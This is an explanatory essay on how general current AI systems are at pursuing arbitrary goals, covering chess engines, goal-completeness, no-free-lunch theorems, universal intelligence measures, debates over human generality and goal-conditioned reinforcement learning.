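# How General Current AI Systems Are at Pursuing Arbitrary Goals Across Domains

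## What does it mean for an AI system to pursue an arbitrary goal?

Artificial intelligence systems differ in the range of goals they can pursue. A chess program pursues one goal, winning at chess, and does so better than any living person. A person can take on almost any goal someone describes and will often make some progress. The AI agents of late 2026, which run on language models, lie between these two. Saying where they lie requires defining "pursuing a goal" and "general" carefully.

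Stockfish, for several years one of the strongest chess engines in the world, can pursue only a very narrow range of goals. The user enters a position and types "go", and the program prints "bestmove" followed by the move it rates highest. It tries to win without being asked, and no command makes it try to lose. Its source code contains a short list of commands, which set up a position, start or stop a search, and adjust settings. The closest thing to a choice of goal is an option to look for checkmate within a given number of moves. An unsupported instruction, such as "order groceries", produces the message "Unknown command".

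Programmers have made chess engines that try to lose. WorstFish, a bot that joined the chess site Lichess in 2021, has Stockfish 14 evaluate each legal move for a tenth of a second or less and then plays the worst one. This takes a little outside code and no new chess knowledge, but it can't force a loss, because an opponent who also wants to lose can decline to win. In *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, a forum thread that Madeleine Birchfield opened in 2021, the chess programmer H G Muller explained that to force a loss, a player must first win nearly all of the opponent's pieces and then use that superiority to drive the remaining king and pawns into giving checkmate. Most of the game therefore looks much like playing to win. Another member, Uri Blass, posted a game in which White forced a program that moves at random to give checkmate on move 65.

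### The basic terms

A *goal* specifies which outcomes count as better. It can be a rule (checkmate the other king), a score (points in a video game) or a sentence (get these groceries to my door by six). A system's *action set* is everything it can do, such as the legal moves in chess or the commands on a computer. A *domain* is a kind of environment with its own states, actions and rules. For the chess engine Stockfish, losing at chess would be a new goal in the same domain, with the same action set. Getting groceries delivered is a goal in a different domain, and Stockfish can't pursue it because it can only make chess moves. Stockfish is a *narrow system*, meaning one that pursues goals of one limited kind in one or a few domains.

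A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action, and in modern systems it is usually a trained neural network. Engineers often produce one by *reinforcement learning*. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they lead to better outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the network to favour those actions. The reward sets the goal during training, so a policy trained to win at Go will keep playing to win even if its user now wants something else. Researchers can avoid this by giving the network the goal as an input. Such a *goal-conditioned policy* can pursue a new goal without retraining, at least when that goal resembles those used in training.

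A *world model* predicts what an action will lead to. Programmers can write a perfect one for chess because the rules determine the result of each move. A shopping program has no such rules, so it must make an educated guess about whether a button will confirm the order or empty the basket.

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most current models also handle images and code. A single reply does nothing outside the conversation. A *language model agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it reads the results of its last step, reasons about them and takes another action through a tool, such as a web browser. The *harness* is the software that runs the loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

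The harness is the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores its notes, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that developers build assumptions into a harness about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. This makes agents harder to measure, because when one fails at a goal, the fault may lie in the model or in the harness.

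### Steering systems

A *steering system* takes a set of actions it can execute and a specification of outcomes, and chooses actions that make those outcomes more likely. The term comes from *Steering systems* (Max H, 2023), an essay about the dangers of powerful AI, and it can describe chess engines, agents and people. The essay first defines the term to cover only systems that steer better than a smart human, but then applies it to weaker ones, and the broader sense is the useful one. Max H uses "system" to mean something that is running, rather than a model or an algorithm in isolation, so a language model stored on a hard drive is not a steering system.

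How well such a system steers is independent of what it steers towards. Stockfish at level 1 and Stockfish at level 9 both steer towards checkmating the opponent, but level 9 is much better at it. Anyone can confirm this aim by reading the code or playing a few games. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by reinforcement learning, is superhuman at steering towards positions where its score exceeds its opponent's. That aim is clear from its play but harder to see in its code, because the parts that matter are neural networks.

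Max H's most general example is a person alone in a room with a set of instructions and an internet-connected computer. The instructions might be to get groceries delivered, have a house built at a certain address, or eradicate malaria worldwide. To get the house built, the person can work remotely as a programmer and hire builders with the wages. If the instructions are to win at chess, even a bad player can download Stockfish and copy its moves. The system in the room therefore steers at least as well as Stockfish at chess, and it can also pursue goals unrelated to chess. How well it steers depends on the person's ability, their inclination to follow the instructions, and how they interpret anything ambiguous.

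Max H thought the language model agents of 2023 fell well short of this, although they could match a person on some tasks that needed only text or calls to other software. That assessment was of agents built around GPT-4 and is now out of date.

The essay also sketches a design in which the goal is a separate component. The system starts with a set of actions, in this case those for controlling a web browser. A planner proposes a few of them. For each one, the system either carries it out or uses a world model to predict the result, including which new actions will then be available. An evaluation function scores the resulting state of the world, and the search continues from the promising states until one scores above a target. No component has to be a steering system by itself. Replacing the evaluation function redirects the search without changing the planner or the world model.

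### Goal-completeness

Liron Shapira calls an AI *goal-complete* if it has this property without limit, meaning that it can take an arbitrary goal as input and output actions that effectively steer towards it. Shapira (2023) introduced the term in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, basing it on a comparison with a result from the theory of computation. Shapira credits Max H's essay as an inspiration.

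A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. One machine's table might add two numbers, while another's might sort a list. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that a single *universal* machine can do the work of any other if its tape begins with a description of that machine. The universal machine's own table never changes, because the new job arrives as input. Similarly, a goal-complete AI would be able to pursue any other AI's goal when given that goal as input. It would steer towards won games if given a chess engine's goal, or towards a steady temperature if given a thermostat's.

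Shapira illustrates the difference with hardware. In 1976, the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits that could only play Breakout. A microwave oven today contains a general-purpose chip and a small program that makes it work as a microwave oven. Stockfish is like the Breakout circuits in that its goal is built in. Shapira expects AI to follow the microwave's pattern, with general-purpose systems directed to specific tasks, but that forecast needs a separate argument.

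The comparison is weakest at the word "effectively". A universal machine reproduces another machine's output exactly, while steering comes in degrees. One commenter on Shapira's post asked about a program that takes random actions until it happens to hit the goal. Such a program accepts any goal at all, and given enough time it might reach many of them. Shapira agreed that steering this slow or this weak is a degenerate case of the concept. That concession seems right, but it means that goal-completeness cannot be a matter of input alone: how strongly the system steers has to count as well. (The same commenter's main objection, that no system can be good at every conceivable goal, concerns the word "arbitrary".)

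### Four things that "general" can mean

The random program shows how a system can be perfectly general in one sense and useless in another. Four properties are worth keeping apart.

- **Range of goals accepted.** How many different outcomes can someone specify to the system? A robot arm that will put any block in any place accepts many goals within one small domain.
- **Range of domains.** In how many kinds of environment can it act? A program that plays dozens of video games, always for the highest score, has one kind of goal and many domains.
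- **Strength of steering.** How much likelier does the system make the outcome? One measure is the success rate. Another is *action efficiency*: how few actions the system needs to reach a goal, compared with people who are also new to the task.
- **New training per goal.** Does a new goal need only a new instruction, or does it need months of retraining? Part of the answer depends on *transfer*, the improvement on one kind of goal that comes from training on another.

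*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) splits the idea into four scales, rating agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, effect on the environment, goal complexity and generality. On generality, the Go program AlphaGo scores 1, a Waymo self-driving car scores 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools score 3. Claude could operate a computer while ChatGPT-3.5 could only converse, but that difference shows up on the other three scales. The generality scale mostly tracks the range of domains and does not separately measure how much training a new goal requires.

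| System | Goals accepted | Domains | Strength of steering | New training for a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A target temperature | Heating one space | Reliable, within the heater's power | None for a new temperature; any other goal needs a different device |
| Stockfish | Winning, plus a few search settings | Chess and a variant with shuffled starting positions | Superhuman | New code, and often a newly trained evaluation |
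| Language model agent | Almost anything a user can put in words | Whatever its tools reach, mainly computers | Varies greatly with the goal | Often none: the goal is part of the prompt |
| Human | Almost anything another person can explain | Digital, physical and social | Some progress on most goals, expert on few | Little to make a start, years to become expert |

The agent and the human look most alike in the column for goals accepted. That column is the easiest to fill because a language model can take any sentence as input, including "eradicate malaria", so accepting a goal is weak evidence that a system can make progress toward it. The comparison should therefore rest mostly on the other columns.

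### Ability and disposition

A system may also be able to reach a goal but not be disposed to pursue it. The person in Max H's room can read the instructions and ignore them. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, including some the models could fulfil. Less obviously, a model can accept a goal and then use only part of its abilities to pursue it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to measure this. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as a fraction:

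goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but only with a noisy instrument. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or one half. A model that measures poorly could build a shorter tower and still score 1, because the denominator depends on what that model can do.

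To estimate full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated the result of combining them. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. The models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning models were left out because they kept inventing the environment's responses. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, though the method still applies to them.

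Failures are therefore harder to interpret than successes. A success shows that the agent can reach the goal, but an agent that fails may lack the ability, may have refused or may have stopped trying early. Safeguards outside the model can also cause failures. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's safeguards pass requests on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 runs without some of those safeguards. A tester who gave both products the same hacking goal could therefore see Fable 5 fail and Mythos 5 succeed, even though both are built on the same model.

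## If no system can be good at every goal, in what sense are humans general?

Goal-completeness is the ability to take an arbitrary goal as input and steer effectively towards it. One objection is that, according to the no-free-lunch theorems, no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. If this objection holds for machines, it also holds for people, yet people clearly pursue a far wider range of goals than a chess engine does.

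### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for a good option by trying options one at a time. A program gets an option's score only by trying it, and it uses the scores so far to choose the next option. They proved that if every possible assignment of scores to options is equally likely, all such programs do equally well on average. A program that always moves towards higher scores finds the highest one no faster, on average, than a program that always moves towards lower scores, and neither beats trying options at random. The proof counts only how many different options a program tries, not how much computing time it uses.

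If three options, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scorings, few enough to check by hand. The aim is to find an option that scores 1.

| Scores of A, B, C | Tries needed in the order A, B, C | Tries needed in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Never | Never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
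| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders succeed on the first try in four of the eight scorings, on the second in two and on the third in one, and fail in the remaining one. The other four orders give the same counts. Choosing what to try next based on earlier scores doesn't help either, because A's score gives no information about the other two. If A scores 0, four scorings remain possible, and B and C each score 1 in two of them.

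Now suppose that neighbouring options tend to score alike, so that 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur and the other six scorings are equally likely. If A scores 0, C is more likely than B to score 1. Trying A and then C finds a 1 within two tries in five of the six scorings, while trying A and then B does so in four. But if 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 are instead each twice as likely as any other scoring, A and then C succeeds within two tries 70% of the time, compared with 80% for A and then B. Wolpert and Macready made the general point that the existence of structure is no reason to prefer a particular program unless the program's design reflects that structure.

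All programs can also tie when some scorings are more likely than others. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint had proved earlier. All programs tie if and only if any two scorings that contain the same scores in a different arrangement are equally likely, so any regularity in where the good options lie breaks the tie. In the example, the three scorings with a single 1 must be equally likely, and so must the three with two 1s.

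### The objection to goal-completeness

In the comments on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, Razied used the theorem to argue against Liron Shapira's concept. Razied treated a goal as an assignment of a value to every possible state of the world. Most such assignments look like noise, such as one that requires a specific position for every atom in the universe. Razied argued that a superintelligence does no better than a program that acts at random when averaged over all possible goals, and that progress in AI amounts to biasing models towards the tiny set of goals that people care about.

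Other commenters answered that the real world has structure. Razied replied that the theorem averages over goals, and that regularities in the world don't limit which states somebody might value. That reply is correct, but the objection has a different weakness, because Wolpert and Macready's programs learn the scores only by trying options, whereas a goal-complete system receives the goal at the start. In the three-option case, a system that can read the scoring picks an option worth 1 on its first try whenever one exists, which is in seven of the eight possible scorings. A random first pick succeeds half the time, so the system that reads its goal does better even when averaged over every possible goal.

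The theorem does apply to what the system does not know, which is mostly how its environment works. An agent may know that it has to open a door but not which of three switches opens it. If every arrangement of working and dead switches is equally likely, as in the table above, no way of choosing among them beats chance. People do better than chance with real switches because real buildings have regularities, such as a switch placed near the door it controls.

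Goals that fix the position of every atom are out of reach for another reason: nobody could write one down, and no person or machine has fine enough control to carry it out. Shapira compared this with computers. Most Turing machines would print vast, nearly random strings of digits that no physical computer could produce, yet people still find it useful to call a laptop Turing-complete. When asked for arguments that humans are goal-complete, Shapira made a more modest claim, that many people, at least in the smartest quarter, can produce plans that they can expect to do much better than random on a very broad range of goals. This claim is consistent with the theorem, but it gives up the literal sense of "arbitrary", so a claim of generality then has to specify which goals and environments it covers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper on definitions of artificial general intelligence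 (AGI), similarly concludes that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks.

How much structure real problems share is partly an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that they share a great deal and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit it. It measures structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Almost all possible strings have no such shortcut, but data like that is very uncommon in practice. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts much of this but asks what the low complexity is relative to, and why. Arguing from the past success of neural networks assumes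 that what worked before will keep working. Justifying that assumption is the philosophical problem of induction, which human learning faces too.

A general preference for simplicity also helps only a little, at least in search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter assumed that random computer programs generate the scorings, which makes simple scorings more likely than complex ones. Some search methods then do beat others, but under weak assumptions no computable method does much better than random. A scoring can be simple and still unhelpful. For example, "0 everywhere except at option 4,000" is short to write down, but every failed try before the right one looks the same. A person or program that searches well in practice is relying on more specific knowledge of the domain.

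### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to define generality exactly deals with the theorem by choosing the weights openly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

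- **π** is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action.
- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what brings reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
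- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. Because the weights are unequal, the standard no-free-lunch theorems do not apply.

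The measure gives narrow systems low scores, as one would expect. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records how much reward each action has earned after each observation, then picks the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner would lose every serious game of chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it exploits simple patterns in a huge number of environments. It is less clear how humans would score. Legg and Hutter thought people would do well in very simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses. They allowed that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people there.

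Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence does not quite fit this question because their agent has to discover its goal from rewards. They considered telling the agent its goal in words but decided that this assumed too much, since even a dog or a cat does not understand a direct explanation. A language model agent usually gets its goal in a sentence, so universal intelligence also tests a skill that such an agent may rarely need.

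Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness worked on approximating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but supports the emphasis on performance across many environments.

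Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, identified a more damaging problem with the measure, which Hutter had helped invent. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the universal Turing machine that runs it, called the *reference machine*. Switching machines changes any K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes but not for this measure. The paper describes an environment in which the first action determines all future reward: one choice brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. A suitable reference machine makes the program for this environment so short that the environment carries 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. Making the programs for all other environments about ten bits longer is enough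 to do this, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

With a related construction, Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, one can choose a reference machine that gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and plans perfectly, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to the lowest on another.

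Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that rankings could shift in this way, though they expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the equations turned out to have no solution. Anyone using the formula therefore still has to decide which environments matter, and does so by choosing the reference machine.

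### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras programming library, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty, in the wording that Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. *Priors* are what a system has built in before it meets the task. *Experience* is the practice or data it gets on the way to acquiring the skill. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test situations differ from the ones it has practised. Leaving out the technical detail, the measure has this shape:

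intelligence ≈ (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience), averaged over the tasks in scope

Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce a high level of skill at almost any single task with enough data or enough hand-written rules. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. By his measure, the first is far more intelligent. A third program reaches that standard without any practice because its programmer wrote the strategy into the code. It gets little credit, since its skill comes from its priors. If the test hands are identical to the practice hands, none of the three has shown much intelligence, because memory would have been enough.

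Legg and Hutter faced the same ambiguity when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but can do little, while the adult can do a great deal, largely because of experience. They decided that learning speed was central to intelligence, and their formula rewards it indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly misses reward while it learns. Chollet's measure explicitly lowers a system's score for prior knowledge and is defined over a stated scope of tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, applies this measure to current systems.

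This measure of efficiency is harder to apply to a language model than to a person. A person's priors come from evolution, and their experience begins at birth. A language model has processed more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes before it receives its first instruction. An evaluator can count that training as priors or as experience, and either choice lowers the model's measured efficiency. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a goal reached, because an agent that books the right flight has succeeded however much text it was trained on. Efficiency matters most when the goal is unlike anything in the training data, since skills learned in training then help least.

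### Are humans general?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares humans with other animals rather than with a mathematical ideal. Bees build hives and beavers build dams. A beaver can't learn to build a hive, but a person can watch both animals and learn to build either structure, even though evolution did not select people for building hives or dams. The comparison shows that humans are much more general than other animals, but not how general they are in absolute terms.

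That second matter became a public dispute in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck at it" because playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and human brains lack the speed and memory to do that.

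Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that no free lunch means, in practice, that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that such an architecture can still be general in the sense that a Turing machine is, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. He was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

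Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, followed up with a paper in February 2026. They deny confusing the two concepts and say that humans have neither. Even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they doubt, they argue that a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is in their view good at chess only by human standards. They would replace AGI as the field's aim with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans cannot.

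Both sides use arguments that prove too much. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it can't pursue any goal without the right program, so Turing-completeness can't be what makes people general. The sliver argument is about all possible functions, and nearly all of those are noise that nobody will ever want to compute. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This counts against being good at literally everything, but it assumes that every task needs a separate share of energy. Skills such as reading, arithmetic and planning each serve many tasks.

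The chess example holds up better, because people do care about chess. It shows that an unaided brain is weak at some goals, even with practice. But few people with something at stake would stay unaided. Like the person in Max H's room, someone who needs to win can beat Carlsen by copying Stockfish's moves. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which animals do and humans can't do at a high level, but people built sonar. In these cases, the skill is in a tool that other people made. The user contributes by recognizing that the tool serves the goal, getting it and using it.

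Humans are general in the sense that they can take up almost any goal another person can explain, start on it with little or no training, and improve by practising or by finding tools and help. This ability depends on regularities in the world that human brains and culture already reflect. In a randomly chosen computable environment, a person might do no better than the crude learner with its table.

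### Which human is the yardstick?

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by human generality. Goldfeder and colleagues separate two claims that people often conflate: that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, and that humanity can produce a specialist for any given task. The definitions of AGI they collect divide in a similar way. One uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which in practice means competing with people who do each job for a living. When Hassabis cites the 747, he is using a civilisation as the standard, because no single person could design and build the plane.

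| Human yardstick | What it can do | AI comparison it suits |
|---|---|---|
| An adult new to the task, without help | Makes some progress on most goals, often within minutes | Unfamiliar games and puzzles |
| An expert | Reaches a high standard in one or two fields after years of training | The work of a particular profession |
| An adult with a computer, money and time | Reaches many digital goals, and physical ones by hiring people | A language model agent with tools |
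| An organisation or a whole society | Builds aircraft, eradicates diseases, invents chess | Large teams of agents |

The third row is the fairest default for judging the range of goals a system can pursue, because an agent typically has a browser, software and sometimes a budget, much like a person in an office. Experts set a harder standard for how well a system reaches one particular goal. A system can beat experts at proving theorems and still do worse than an ordinary adult at running a small shop, and averaging the two results would hide both facts. Any comparison with humans also needs matching tools, because a chess game in which only the agent can run Stockfish mostly measures how well Stockfish plays.

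## How far can narrow systems be pointed at new goals?

Giving a narrow system a new goal can take a few changed lines of code or a new training run, depending on where its current goal is encoded. Programmers wrote part of a chess engine's goal by hand and can rewrite that part. In a program that learned by playing against itself, the goal has shaped millions of network weights. Some later systems take the goal as an input, and the most flexible of them accept almost any scoring rule, but each works in only one environment.

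### Where a game-playing program keeps its goal

Stockfish has three main parts. The move generator contains the rules of chess. The search tries out sequences of moves by both players. The evaluation, a small neural network in recent versions, estimates how good the position at the end of each sequence is for a player who wants to win. The goal of winning is built into both the search, which gives checkmate the highest score, and the evaluation, which learned its estimates from ordinary chess.

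Suppose a programmer wants Stockfish to bring a white knight to the square f5. The move generator needs no change, and the search needs only a new stopping rule that counts a white knight on f5 as a win. A knight can reach any square on an empty board in at most six moves, and Stockfish routinely looks further ahead than that, so the search alone would often find a route or show that Black can prevent it. The evaluation function wouldn't help, because it estimates White's chances of winning the game rather than of getting a knight to f5. For a goal beyond the reach of the search, such as keeping the knight on f5 for thirty moves, the programmer would have to train a new evaluation function.

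Losing is harder, and reversing the scores isn't enough. Imagine that White has two moves. After move A, Black can either checkmate White or make a move that forces White to checkmate Black. After move B, the game is a draw whatever Black does. The ordinary evaluation scores A as a loss for White because it assumes that Black will try to win. WorstFish, which reverses the scores, would therefore choose A. But if Black also wants to lose, Black will force White to win. A search that counts White's defeat as a success, and assumes that Black will try to prevent it, chooses B and gets a draw. Changing the score for checkmate is easy, but to judge unfinished positions the engine would need a new evaluation, trained on games in which both sides try to lose.

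Even the search contains some assumptions about the goal. To save time, Stockfish checks what would happen if a player skipped a turn, and stops examining the line if that player would still be doing very well. This works because an extra move almost always helps in ordinary chess. But when both sides are trying to lose, having to move often ruins a player's plan.

In *Steering systems*, Max H raises the related question of whether Stockfish would steer around a ban on certain openings or moves and still win. Such a ban changes the available moves but not the goal. If the programmer puts the ban in the move generator, the search will plan around it, because every line it examines obeys the ban. If the ban covers only the move that Stockfish finally plays, the search will still rely on future moves that Stockfish can't make.

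DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) also starts with the rules and a search, but it learns everything else by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs. The policy assigns each legal move a probability, which guides the search, and the value estimates the final result. DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. The method transfers to a new goal much better than any one trained network. If the chess network's goal were changed to losing, its value estimates would be wrong, and its policy would steer the search away from the blunders it now needed to consider. A new round of self-play with a different reward would fix this.

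MuZero also learns its world model. Given a position and a move, the model predicts an internal summary of what comes next, along with any reward. It is trained only to make these summaries useful for predicting reward, value and policy, so they don't have to describe the whole board or screen. The model can omit anything that doesn't affect the score. If it omits the background colour in a video game, for example, a new goal involving that colour would require a new world model too.

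| Part | Stockfish | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or world model | Hand-written, still valid | Hand-written, still valid | Learned, and may lack details that the new goal needs |
| Search | Still valid, except for some shortcuts | Still valid | Still valid |
| Choice of moves to examine | Hand-tuned for winning | Needs retraining | Needs retraining |
| Evaluation of positions | Needs replacing | Needs retraining | Needs retraining |

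Max H's design, in which only the evaluation function changes with the goal, works only if the planner and the world model don't depend on the old goal. Max H notes that with a perfect world model and unlimited time, the planner could be very crude, because it could simply search everything. Real programs never have that much time, and the parts that make them fast are mostly the parts that training has fitted to one goal. (The boundary between search and network isn't always clean either, since some game-playing networks appear to do a little planning internally.)

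### Giving the goal to the network

An ordinary value function, V(s), estimates how much reward a system can expect from state s onwards. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) added the goal as a second input, V(s, g). For the knight, s would be the position and g the target square. A network trained with most of the 64 squares as targets has a reasonable chance of handling a new one, because routes to neighbouring squares have much in common.

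Early in training, such a network almost never reaches its target, so almost every attempt earns no reward and gives it nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) got around this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* by relabelling failures. If the knight was supposed to reach f5 but ended up on c4, the training procedure stores the same moves a second time as a successful attempt to reach c4. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) turned the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man into a navigation task with 148 possible target positions. A standard learning algorithm failed completely at this task until they added hindsight relabelling.

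The designer still has to choose the family of goals before training starts. Touati and Ollivier point out that a network that has learned to reach single positions can't go to whichever of two positions is nearer, or reach one position while avoiding another.

DeepMind built XLand (2021), a simulated 3D playground with coloured objects, ramps and other players, to train agents on a very large family of goals. A short formal expression specifies each goal, such as holding a purple sphere, or standing near a yellow pyramid while staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent receives this expression as an input, together with a first-person view. The final generation of agents trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. These agents earned at least some reward on all but a handful of the computer-generated tasks held out of training, and that handful was impossible even for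 people. They also made progress on hand-designed games they had never played, including hide and seek and capture the flag. An agent can earn some reward without doing a task well, but one that had only memorised its training tasks would not have earned reward on so many new ones.

AdA, or Adaptive Agent (2023), played a harder version of XLand in which some of the rules were hidden. For example, bringing two objects together might turn them into the object the goal required, and the agent had to discover this by experimenting. It had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, while its network weights stayed fixed. On hand-designed tasks outside its training set, it improved about as quickly as human players. However, both agents could use only XLand's few actions and accept only goals written in XLand's vocabulary, and the held-out tasks were new combinations of familiar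 elements.

### Learning where each policy leads

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, goals don't have to come from a fixed family. The agent first learns about its environment without any rewards. Someone then supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to every state, and the agent acts on it without further training or planning. This is possible because a policy's results depend on which states it visits and how much each state is worth, and the agent can learn about the visits before it receives the reward function.

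For a given policy and starting point, the *successor measure* is the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose an agent moves left or right at each step along a row of three rooms, and stays where it is if it walks into an outer wall. Each step of delay halves the weight of a visit. An agent that starts in the middle room and always moves right enters the right room on its first step and stays there, which gives that room a weighted total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 visits.

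The table compares an agent that always moves left with one that always moves right, under two reward functions. The "one prize" reward gives 1 point for each visit to the right room. The "two prizes" reward gives 2 points in the left room and 3 in the right.

| Start | Policy | Visits to left, middle, right | Value with one prize | Value with two prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Always left | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
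| Left | Always right | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | Always left | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle | Always right | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Right | Always left | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Always right | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each value is the sum, across rooms, of the number of visits times the points. With one prize, the agent should always go right. With two prizes, an agent in the left room should stay there, because 4 points now and soon are worth more than 3 points after a walk, while an agent in the middle room should go right. The visit counts are the same in both cases, so changing the goal requires only redoing this arithmetic with the new points.

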